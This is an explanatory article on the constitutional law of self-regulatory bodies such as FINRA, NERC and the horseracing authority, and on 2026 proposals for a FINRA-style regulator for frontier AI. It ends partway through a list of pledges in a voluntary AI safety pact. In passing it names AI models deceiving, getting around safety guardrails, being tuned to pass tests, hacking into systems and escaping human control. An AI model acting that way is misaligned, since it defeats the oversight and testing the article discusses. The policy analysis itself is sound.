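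Congress tried again in 1937. This time, boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, but the prices bound nobody until a federal commission approved them, and the commission could reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance."

### FINRA tries to expel Alpine

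FINRA had ordered Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, to stop certain conduct. It later accused Alpine of violating the order and began an expedited proceeding that could end in expulsion. As the administrative law blog Notice & Comment explains, an expulsion would take effect immediately, and Alpine could ask the SEC to review it only afterwards. A broker-dealer generally has to belong to FINRA, so Alpine would have been out of business while it waited for the review.

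Alpine asked a federal court to intervene. As the law firm Sidley (2024) summarizes the case, Alpine argued that Congress has given FINRA too much power if FINRA is private, and that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause if it is part of the government. The clause requires the president to appoint the most senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and allows Congress to let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser ones. Nobody appointed FINRA's officials in any of these ways.

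The trial court rejected both arguments. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities*, the court held that FINRA is private, so the Appointments Clause does not apply, and that the SEC's power to review all of FINRA's decisions satisfies the nondelegation doctrine.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the timing of that review and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the merits or the time for Alpine to request review had run out (Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024)). The judges thought Alpine would probably win its nondelegation argument because expulsion would shut it out of the whole industry before any government official had considered the case. Alpine might go out of business before the SEC could reverse FINRA's decision.

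In a narrow ruling, the judges let the expedited proceeding continue, and the 2–1 majority did not decide Alpine's main constitutional challenges (Morgan Lewis, 2024). They considered only whether Alpine would probably win its case. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, so the larger questions about FINRA remain open.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to sanctions other than expulsion, such as FINRA's bar on Lykos, which was in force for years before the SEC ruled on it. The court did not settle whether the SEC must also review bars on individuals, or expulsions after an ordinary hearing, before they take effect.

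### The rule about horseshoes

State commissions used to regulate horseracing. In 2020 Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which replaced their separate rules for thoroughbreds with national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety. A private nonprofit company, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, writes and enforces the rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which mostly works on consumer protection and competition, supervises it.

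Congress modeled the Act on the 1938 law behind FINRA but left out the SEC's power to rewrite rules. The FTC had 60 days to decide on each rule the Authority proposed, and it had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act and with earlier rules. When the Authority restricted the kinds of horseshoes allowed in races, the FTC told objectors that it had no power to question the Authority's view. In the truck bridge example, the official could check whether a 20-ton limit was consistent with the bridge law, but not whether it was sensible.

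In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional because the FTC had to accept the Authority's policy choices. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, using nearly the same words as the law that gives the SEC power over FINRA's rules.

All three appeals courts that have considered the amended Act agree that the amendment fixed the problem with the rules. The Authority still writes the first draft of every rule, but the Fifth Circuit explained in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) that this is not a problem as long as the FTC can overrule what the Authority proposes. The challengers also objected that a bad rule might bind people before the FTC changed it. The judges answered that the FTC could postpone a new rule's effective date.

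These courts considered what the FTC has the power to do and did not require it to intervene often. The SEC has the power to rewrite an SRO's rules but has seldom used it. The legal problem is different when an agency has enough power but accepts a private body's word without checking it. The SEC did this when it approved the options clearing house's capital plan, and the D.C. Circuit sent the plan back to the agency under securities and administrative law, without raising a constitutional question.

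### Searches, fines and lawsuits

The courts disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority can investigate people, subpoena their records, search their property, fine them and sue for court orders against them without asking the FTC. A separate private organization does this work in doping cases. A person the Authority punishes can have an administrative law judge, a government hearing officer, decide the case *de novo*. The FTC can then review the case *de novo* or decline to. Meanwhile, the penalty applies unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

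The Fifth Circuit describes a veterinarian who forgot to clear out his trailer after a ban on a substance took effect. Two weeks later, the Authority's investigators searched the trailer and found two buckets of the substance. He had bought it long before the ban, and the Authority conceded that he had not tried to use it on a horse. The Authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

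| Date | Court | Power to write rules | Power to enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit | Unlawful | Not decided |
| 2023 | Sixth Circuit | Lawful after the amendment | Lawful |
| 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Lawful after the amendment | Unlawful |
| 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Lawful after the amendment | Lawful |
| June 2025 | Supreme Court | Sent all three cases back | Sent all three cases back |
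| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Lawful | Lawful |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Lawful | Unlawful |

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three nearby states, upheld the Authority's enforcement powers for two main reasons. The FTC can decide afresh whether a penalty was right, and it can write rules about how the Authority enforces the law, for example to prevent overly broad subpoenas. In the court's second ruling, Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say" over enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). Because the challengers attacked the Act as a whole, they had to show that it would be unconstitutional in every situation. The Sixth Circuit held in 2023 that the FTC's ability to control enforcement through rules was enough to defeat their claim.

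Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan of the Fifth Circuit thought the FTC's review came too late. By the time the FTC sees a case, the Authority may have searched someone's barn, charged them and fined them, and each of those steps is an exercise of government power. People who settle may never get a ruling from the FTC. Duncan cited a woman who settled her appeal after the Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years. The FTC also has no part in the Authority's lawsuits, before or after they are filed.

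Duncan also rejected the idea that the FTC could fix this by requiring the Authority to get permission first. Congress gave the Authority the powers to investigate and sue, and an agency cannot use a rule to change which body holds them.

The two courts were partly answering different questions. The Sixth Circuit asked whether the FTC could keep the Authority in check if it wanted to, while the Fifth Circuit asked whether the Authority could act against someone without the FTC's agreement. The point about settlements is strong, and it also applies to finance, where many penalties never reach the SEC. But if the Fifth Circuit is right that investigating someone is an exercise of government power that the agency must control, reviewing penalties before they take effect would not be enough to make an SRO constitutional.

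FINRA also investigates and fines people without asking the SEC first. Duncan distinguished FINRA from the horseracing authority because the SEC has much stronger tools than the FTC. The SEC can investigate violations and enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause, or take away its role. Under the horseracing law, the FTC can do none of these things. Duncan expressly left open whether FINRA is constitutional. He also noted that the older decisions upholding FINRA had considered its rules and not its enforcement powers.

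### What the Supreme Court added

The Supreme Court sent the horseracing cases back so that the appeals courts could consider its 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. That case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private company manages the fund and produces the financial projections that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to calculate how much each telecom carrier must pay.

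The Court upheld the arrangement. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can review its work *de novo*, and the projections have no effect until the FCC accepts them. The company makes no policy and is "just doing arithmetic," in the Court's words. The case clarified the constitutional test but did little to settle the horseracing dispute, because the company, unlike the horseracing authority, does not conduct searches. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits kept to their earlier conclusions.

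The Supreme Court may have to settle the dispute. Oklahoma and other states asked it in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority responded on August 28, according to its *Certificate of Compliance* (2026). The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the Act still applies in Texas and Mississippi, but not in Louisiana, which has separately blocked it. As of July, the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

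The same article describes an April 2026 ruling on the Authority's fees. The Authority had charged more where races offered more prize money, and the racetrack company Churchill Downs sued over a bill of roughly $2 million. A federal trial court in Kentucky held that the Administrative Procedure Act applied to the fee formula and that the formula was arbitrary and capricious. The court questioned the Sixth Circuit's reasoning about the Act but had to follow it. The Authority now charges a fee for each horse that starts a race.

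### How the three agencies compare

In these cases, courts have asked whether the agency can change the private body's rules, whether it can step in before a serious penalty causes harm, and whether it decides for itself if the penalty was right. The Fifth Circuit has also asked whether the agency can enforce the rules itself.

| | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC | FTC over the Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
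| Changing rules | Can rewrite them | Can reject a standard or order a new one, but not rewrite it | Can rewrite them since the amendment |
| When penalties start | Bars and expulsions usually at once, though not Alpine's; an appeal to the SEC puts other penalties on hold | On the 31st day after NERC files them, or later | Usually at once |
| Reviewing penalties | Reads the record for itself and can cancel or reduce them | Can cancel or change them | Decides *de novo* if it takes the case |
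| Enforcing rules itself | Yes | Yes | No |

FERC can reject a standard because it disagrees with NERC about what the public interest requires, but it can't rewrite the standard. That limit looks like a weakness because some courts have suggested that an agency needs the power to edit a private body's rules, as Thomas notes in his design for an AI body. But the power the FTC lacked in 2022 was much closer to FERC's power to reject standards than to a power to rewrite them.

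Moot's proposal that FERC approve any rationally explained standard would have given up part of this advantage. The constitutional risk would be small if FERC adopted that approach voluntarily, since FERC could later abandon it, but greater if Congress wrote it into the statute, which would put FERC in much the same position as the FTC when people complained about the horseshoe rule. Requiring FERC to give NERC's expertise "due weight" is safer because FERC can still reject a standard.

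### When the president can fire the reviewers

Another case involving the FTC concerned who controls the supervising agencies. Congress had allowed the president to remove FTC commissioners only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. President Trump removed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without one. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it.

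The Constitution gives "the executive power" to the president. The six justices in the majority reasoned that anyone who uses that power must therefore answer to the president, who must be free to fire them. In their view, executive power includes issuing binding regulations, deciding cases inside an agency and suing in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

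The Court ruled only on the FTC, but FERC's commissioners have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service considers legally precarious. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, listed the SEC among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset. The same day, the Court upheld the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history.

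None of this reduces an agency's legal power over an SRO, so it should not make an SRO less subordinate. It may strengthen the claim that FINRA ultimately answers to someone whom voters elected. But it makes the agency's last word less reliable as an independent check. The power to review a record afresh lets SEC commissioners correct an SRO's mistake, as in Lykos's case, but a commissioner who fears dismissal could use it to reach the result that the White House wants.

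Courts can still demand evidence and reasons from the agency. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority large enough to need votes from the minority party. Either rule would make it harder for one party to control an agency, but could also slow the agency or stop it from acting.

### Would an AI body be constitutional?

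Zac Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that such a body would be unconstitutional because FINRA already is. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which had recently made the same argument in a court brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. He says FINRA's staff examine firms, enforce federal law and write regulations, but none of them were appointed in the way the Appointments Clause requires for federal officers. Stronger SEC supervision would not answer this objection, which concerns how the officials were chosen.

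The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the Horseracing Authority, even though it ruled against the Authority on enforcement. It relied on a 1995 Supreme Court case about Amtrak, the passenger railroad. Under that case, a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by a special law to pursue governmental objectives and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Authority met none of these conditions. It was a Delaware company that existed before the Act, and it chooses its own directors.

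An AI body might be a closer case. Thomas wants Congress to make membership compulsory, and he suggests that the statute might have to name the first independent directors. After that, the developers would elect the industry directors and the board would choose the independent ones. The supervising agency could only veto the board's choices. Without permanent government power to appoint a majority of the directors, the body would probably still count as private under the Amtrak test. *Slaughter* partly supports Morgan, because an AI body would exercise much of what the Court called executive power, but that case was about people who were already government officers.

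If the body is private, the nondelegation doctrine applies, and Thomas designed much of his proposal with it in mind. The supervising agency would have to approve every rule. It could set the body a deadline for proposing a rule on a subject, then write its own if the response was inadequate. It could also enforce the rules directly, punish the body for failing to enforce them, and hear appeals. These powers would give the agency most of what the Fifth Circuit found the FTC lacked.

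Thomas would also limit the subjects on which the agency can edit rules and require it to give reasons, because he worries that political appointees might take over the drafting. The Fifth Circuit upheld the FTC's editing power partly because it was broad, covering anything "in furtherance of the purposes" of the Act. Requiring reasons seems harmless, but if Congress limited the subjects too tightly, it could recreate the flaw of 2022.

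Thomas and Morgan disagree more sharply about the board. After *Slaughter*, Thomas sees a board that the president cannot fire as the best protection against policy that swings with each election. Morgan objects that such a board would use government power without answering to the president. Giving the government more control over the board wouldn't resolve the conflict. In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC's power to appoint the private company's board counted in the arrangement's favor, but under the Amtrak test, the same power could help turn an AI body into a government agency, and its directors would then need proper appointments.

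Thomas expects AI developers to support enforcement partly because each wants its rivals to face scrutiny, but *Carter Coal* (1936) treated power over one's rivals as the main danger. The Horseracing Authority survived a challenge on this point because the Act bars people with a financial interest in the horses from its board. Thomas would give developers some board seats but have independent members outnumber them by two or three. That is more protection than the coal companies' rivals had, but less than Congress gave racehorse owners.

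Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, takes a position between Thomas and Morgan in a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He accepts much of the practical case for private experts. The government knows less about AI than the developers do, its procedures are slow, and other countries may be more willing to accept evaluations from an independent body than from the US government alone. Frazier calls this case serious but incomplete, because self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

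The Alpine ruling suggests one such barrier. Thomas would leave the heaviest penalties, such as suspending a released model, to the supervising agency. But a model would need to pass the private body's safety evaluations before release, and he does not say what happens to it while a developer appeals a refusal. Holding back one model is less drastic than expelling a firm from its industry, so a court might allow it. But if the delay put a small developer out of business, the developer could argue, as Alpine did, that the government's review had come too late. Releasing the model during the appeal would defeat the purpose of testing it first. The agency would need a way to review refusals quickly, probably within days or weeks.

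## A FINRA-style body for frontier AI: the 2026 proposals

Twice in the summer of 2026, the US government and an AI developer disagreed about whether a model was safe to release and had no procedure for settling the dispute. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, both companies called the government's response excessive for the safety problems it had identified. Thomas writes that informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions.

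President Trump had signed an order on AI in early June, but it did not fill this gap. The review it created was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July the heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) all favored outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous models. They differed on which existing regulator to copy.

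### Thomas's design

Thomas was still a law student when he published his first version in April. Google's paper, published two months later, links to it. His July version, the most detailed of the proposals, changes several parts of the first.

In April, Thomas wanted Congress to build on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that most large developers already belong to, and to give each company a seat on the board. By July he had decided that a seat for each company would make the board too large and help individual companies push rules that suited them. Instead, the companies would elect the industry directors together. Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three, similar to FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

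A new independent director would need the support of most of the industry directors and most of the existing independent directors. Thomas wants directors whom the industry respects, but this rule would also let the industry block anyone it considered too strict. Directors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

Technical staff would draft the rules, with help from employees on loan from the companies. The board would vote on each rule, and the supervising agency would then have to approve it. Thomas's April version would have let small changes, such as an updated test, take effect at once. The July version requires approval for every new rule and mentions no fast track. That could become a problem if tests go out of date within months.

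Thomas would give the agency both FERC's power to order a standard on a particular subject and the SEC's power to write rules itself. The agency could request a rule by a statutory deadline and impose its own if the body failed to respond adequately. In the cold-weather case, FERC had to ask NERC a second time for clear limits on when a plant owner could excuse itself from freeze protection. With this fallback power, FERC could have written those limits itself in 2024. Thomas expects that the threat of an agency-written rule would usually be enough, because the industry would rather draft the rules itself.

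Every frontier model would have to pass safety tests before its developer could deploy it, even for internal use only. Separate enforcement staff would audit how the developer chose its data, trained the model and monitored it after release. If the developer contested a finding, the body would first look for a settlement that fixed the problem. Formal hearings would be rare, and a developer that lost one could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency, then to a federal court. Thomas does not say how closely any of them would examine the finding.

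He would build the agency from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. The staff who test models before release would become the core of the new agency, which would also be part of Commerce. Those who develop standards would stay at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator. The agency would also decide which companies count as frontier developers, because those companies would bear the costs and elect directors. At first, the threshold would be training any model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.

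A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, which Thomas thinks would need to pay its engineers roughly $1 million a year. He hopes that spreading the cost would reduce any single developer's influence over the budget. The funders would not be fully separate from the developers, though, because Google both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

### Google's paper and Hassabis's essay

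Google proposed its version, a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). The paper cites FINRA, NERC, state bar associations and the American Medical Association (AMA) as precedents. The AMA is a poor match because doctors do not have to join it, and Thomas treats compulsory membership as a key feature of an SRO.

Eventually the FARO would adopt technical standards, and independent auditors would test models against them. Until those standards exist, each developer would publish a safety framework, and auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate tests and safeguards.

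This kind of audit can catch a developer that skips its own tests, but not one whose tests are too easy. In the truck bridge example, the auditor would confirm that the engineers had inspected the bridge as their manual required, without checking whether 20 tons was safe.

Google is vague about how binding the arrangement would be. The FARO would "identify and enforce" safety measures, but the white paper does not say that it could stop a release. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, the company's own summary (Walker, 2026), calls the audits voluntary. A developer could correct a problem before the auditor finalized the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. The white paper describes no appeal. It names Commerce, Treasury and Energy as possible supervisors. Either NIST or the FARO could replace the initial computing threshold, so the body might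 help decide whom it regulates, which Thomas wanted to prevent.

The FARO would focus on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and leave most other harms to existing laws. The Tech Policy Press article *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that Google is thereby helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

Hassabis runs Google's AI laboratory, but his personal essay of July 14, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, goes further than the company's paper. He proposes a "Standards Body" that would develop the tests and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Besides cyber and biological risks, the tests could cover deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. The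 body would update them perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so that nobody could tune a model to pass them.

At first, developers would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the danger seemed serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

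Hassabis wants federal oversight but does not name the agency. He also does not say what a developer could do if its model failed, which is a bigger omission in his plan than in Google's because his plan would keep a failed model off the market.

### The plan from the Treasury

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it. The plan aimed to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about AI's cybersecurity risks as well as developers frustrated by inconsistent treatment. Both industries would help set the safety standards. According to Claims Journal, it was unclear what tests the plan would require, who would pay for them, or what the SEC would do.

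| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Bessent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards? | The body's staff, with approval from its board and the agency | The FARO, working with federal experts | The Standards Body | The new body, with a role for the AI and finance industries |
| Who tests models? | The body; the agency would have evaluators too | Developers at first, later independent auditors | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Unclear |
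| Who supervises? | An agency built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | An unnamed federal overseer | The SEC |
| Who can block a release? | The body, if a model fails its tests | Not stated | Nobody at first; later the body, if a model fails | Unclear |
| Where can a developer appeal? | The board, the agency, then a court | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |
| What standard of review applies? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear |

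The last row is empty, so it is unclear how much power any of these bodies would have. If the agency reviewed the evidence afresh, as the SEC does with FINRA's penalties, it could replace the body's finding with its own. If the agency had to accept any reasonable finding, the private body would in practice decide which models Americans could use.

### Regulating developers directly

About a month before Hassabis's essay, Amodei suggested a framework modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), SiliconANGLE reported. The FAA is a government agency that writes safety rules itself and certifies aircraft designs. In a close copy for AI, public officials would set the standards, judge the test results and reject models that failed. A developer that disagreed would probably go to court, where judges tend to defer to an agency's technical findings.

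This has some clear advantages. The companies would not elect any of the people who judge their rivals, and the constitutional objection to private power would no longer apply. A developer would also not have to argue its case before a private board and then before an agency.

Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give an agency most of an SRO's advantages. It could fund the agency through industry fees, exempt it from civil-service pay limits and the usual rulemaking timetable, and put industry experts on its committees. He argues that Congress has never done this. That is a little too strong, because bank fees already fund much of federal bank supervision. Bank regulators can also pay more than the ordinary government scale, though they pay nowhere near $1 million.

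Thomas also prefers an SRO because the president could not fire its directors. But the agency that approves the SRO's rules and hears its appeals would be as exposed to presidential pressure as an FAA for AI would be.

Direct regulation would also rely on companies' knowledge. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and investigators criticized that arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

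### Capture

Critics of the FINRA model worry most about who would control the body. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for SROs but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. He warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense.

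Thomas acknowledges that finance's SROs have had scandals. He points out that the price-fixing affair of the 1990s led the SEC to require more public members on the governing board. FINRA set up a whistleblower office after Bernard Madoff's fraud. A new body could start with these reforms in place. However, each reform came after the damage, and Thomas himself argues that AI regulation must act before harm occurs because the harm may be irreversible. FINRA's record of learning from its failures is therefore less reassuring for AI, where the first failure could be catastrophic.

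The small number of companies makes capture easier to attempt but also easier to notice. An AI body might have a dozen members, each with great political influence. Thomas acknowledges this concentration of power but expects the agency and the public to watch a dozen companies more closely than anyone can watch thousands of brokers. He also notes that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, which an SRO would partly replace with public procedures.

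Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy supports the model, but he thinks a body with so few members needs extra safeguards. In *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he proposed that members have no control over who the rules cover and that any compulsory regime expire after five years unless Congress renews it. An expiry date would give Congress a regular chance to fix a captured body, but the companies could also demand weaker rules in exchange for supporting renewal.

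Industry can also gain influence through funding. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded testing to the credit-rating agencies of 2008, whose income came from the companies they rated. They doubt that a public majority on the board is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

They propose dividing the work. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would fund shared testing tools, and independent institutions such as the research organization RAND would evaluate the models. Developers would also have to commit funding and model access together, for several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This addresses the funding problem more directly than Thomas's levy does, but the three do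 not say where the outside money would come from.

### Whether finance is a good model

A FINRA for AI has appeal but probably would not remain self-regulating for long, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted exchanges to take the lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door." Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the SROs' rules and penalties.

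The article predicts the same pressure in AI. A refusal to certify a model could cost a company billions of dollars, so courts and politicians would demand close supervision of whoever made that decision. Each extra approval and appeal would then reduce the speed that justified a private body.

The electricity cases give this warning mixed support. FERC has supervised NERC closely since 2007, yet NERC still writes the standards, so an agency can supervise a private body closely without absorbing it. The cold-weather standards were slow mostly because of drafting and voting, not FERC's reviews. FINRA has also survived tighter supervision so far. According to Hoefer, FINRA changed its expulsion rules after the Alpine ruling, and in April 2026 a federal trial court rejected Alpine's broader challenge.

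The Cato Institute's article proposes several smaller bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set common thresholds and minimum tests. Private experts could develop tests, audit companies and recommend repairs. The government would decide whether to fine a developer or block a model, or an agency would promptly and independently review any such decision before it took effect.

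The article also suggests how to handle a model while its developer appeals, a question Thomas does not discuss. Congress could set deadlines for the agency's review and decide in advance whether the developer may release the model with temporary safeguards. That would reduce the risk of ruining a company before the government has ruled. It would work badly if the dispute were about whether those safeguards were strong enough.

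Splitting up the work has its own drawbacks. A general-purpose model might have to satisfy several bodies before release, and developers might look for the most lenient one. The article acknowledges the second problem and relies on CAISI's minimum tests to contain it. It also lists loss of control over AI systems among the real risks, but no existing agency obviously specializes in that the way the health department specializes in disease.

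The comparison with finance also fails because examiners of AI developers would learn more sensitive information. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI body would have early access to every frontier model, which would make it a target for foreign spies.

They add that the science of testing is unsettled. Models outgrow benchmarks, and a certificate may no longer describe a system that has changed since it was issued. They would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single set of scores. This approach resembles Google's procedural audits and has the same weakness, since a company can follow a process and still misjudge the risk.

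### Who would have the expertise

The SEC has more experience than any other agency in supervising SROs, but Thomas argues that it lacks the technical knowledge and security-clearance arrangements needed to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. Nguyen and colleagues are less concerned about the SEC and say that a body reporting to it "could be a reasonable answer." They worry that people who can test frontier models properly are scarce everywhere and increasingly work for private companies. Outside testers also see only what each developer chooses to show them, one release at a time.

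The earlier cases show why the agency needs its own experts. The SEC approved the options clearing house's capital target without seeing the analysis behind it, whereas FERC, which employs engineers, checked the western reserve standard against the data. An agency that could not interpret a biological-risk test could not check a developer's conclusions about that risk, even if Congress gave it full power to decide the question afresh.

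Building the agency from CAISI would address much of this. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also treats CAISI as a starting point, noting that developers already work with it on pre-release evaluations. But CAISI would have to compete with the private body and the developers for the same few specialists while paying government salaries. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, but these would take several years to help.

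### From a draft order to a voluntary pact

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that administration officials had circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. Progress had reportedly stalled by August 28, according to Hess (2026) in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

Thomas says that compulsory membership and binding rules require a statute, so even a signed order would have left both to Congress. Without a statute, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust claims. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the group's standards.

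Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had produced a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act by early June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, mentions the draft alongside OpenAI's blueprint, which would write recent state AI laws into a federal framework.

The White House meanwhile pursued voluntary review. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to a framework that lets the government examine frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The public therefore could not see which models the framework covered or what its thresholds were. The SEC and FERC, by contrast, publish an SRO's proposed rules and invite objections before approving them.

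On September 29, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson announced that they were preparing a self-regulatory pact with the frontier developers. Trump wanted "tremendous self-regulation," while Johnson promised internal and external review and "consequences" for companies that fell short. Gold and Talcott (2026) observed in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the unreleased pact raised questions about how anyone would enforce it.

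## Self-regulation with no agency above it: the grid before 2005 and the AI body planned in 2026

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the pact the same day. No agency can enforce it, and a standards body that three of those companies were then planning would also have no agency overseeing it. The American power industry had a similar arrangement from 1968 to 2005.

### Peer pressure on the grid

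From 1962, power companies coordinated through an informal committee that wrote voluntary guides for running their connected transmission lines. A major blackout hit the Northeast in 1965. In 1968, following recommendations from the Federal Power Commission (FERC's predecessor), the industry formed the National Electric Reliability Council, which later became NERC.

The Council used criteria submitted by its members to write common ones, which were voluntary. Compliance depended entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to First and Faugust. Self-interest was a strong motive because one company's failure can spread to its neighbors on a connected grid, which a later NERC president described as "only as strong as its weakest link." Every company therefore wants the others to be careful.

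By the late 1990s the industry was becoming more competitive, and people inside and outside it doubted that peer pressure would still work. A company that trims the trees near its power lines pays the whole cost, while neighboring companies get much of the benefit. Companies are less willing to accept this when their neighbors are also competing for their customers.

In December 1997, a panel appointed by the Council recommended that the Council gain the power to enforce mandatory standards, under independent governance and federal oversight. A Department of Energy task force reached much the same conclusion in its final report, published in September 1998. Of the report's 28 recommendations, 15 concerned turning the Council into an SRO.

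Within about a year, the Council redesigned itself with an independent board, a process for drafting standards and an enforcement program, but only Congress could make the standards binding. The industry then argued over draft legislation, especially regional arrangements and the division of power between the states and the federal government. In February 1999 the Council's board approved a compromise text. Public and private utilities, large electricity customers and Enron supported it. Members of Congress put the text into several bills, but none passed.

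### What changed after the 2003 blackout

The August 2003 blackout cut off power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's standards and that the violations contributed directly to the blackout, so the industry had already written at least some of the precautions it needed. But under the voluntary system, NERC could do little to a company that ignored a standard. Binding rules might not have prevented the blackout, since companies break those too.

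Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in August 2005, using almost word for word the text that the Council's board had approved six and a half years earlier. The Act let FERC certify a single body whose standards and fines would be binding, subject to FERC's review.

The Act also required the private body to be independent of the companies it regulated while giving them fair representation. It had to charge reasonable fees, use impartial procedures for penalties, and give the public notice of its proposals and a chance to comment. The body also had to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico because the grid crosses borders. FERC certified NERC as that body in 2006.

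### The "morally binding" pact

The September 2026 pact is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), six people signed it with Trump: Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Amodei for Anthropic.

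Each company promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems.
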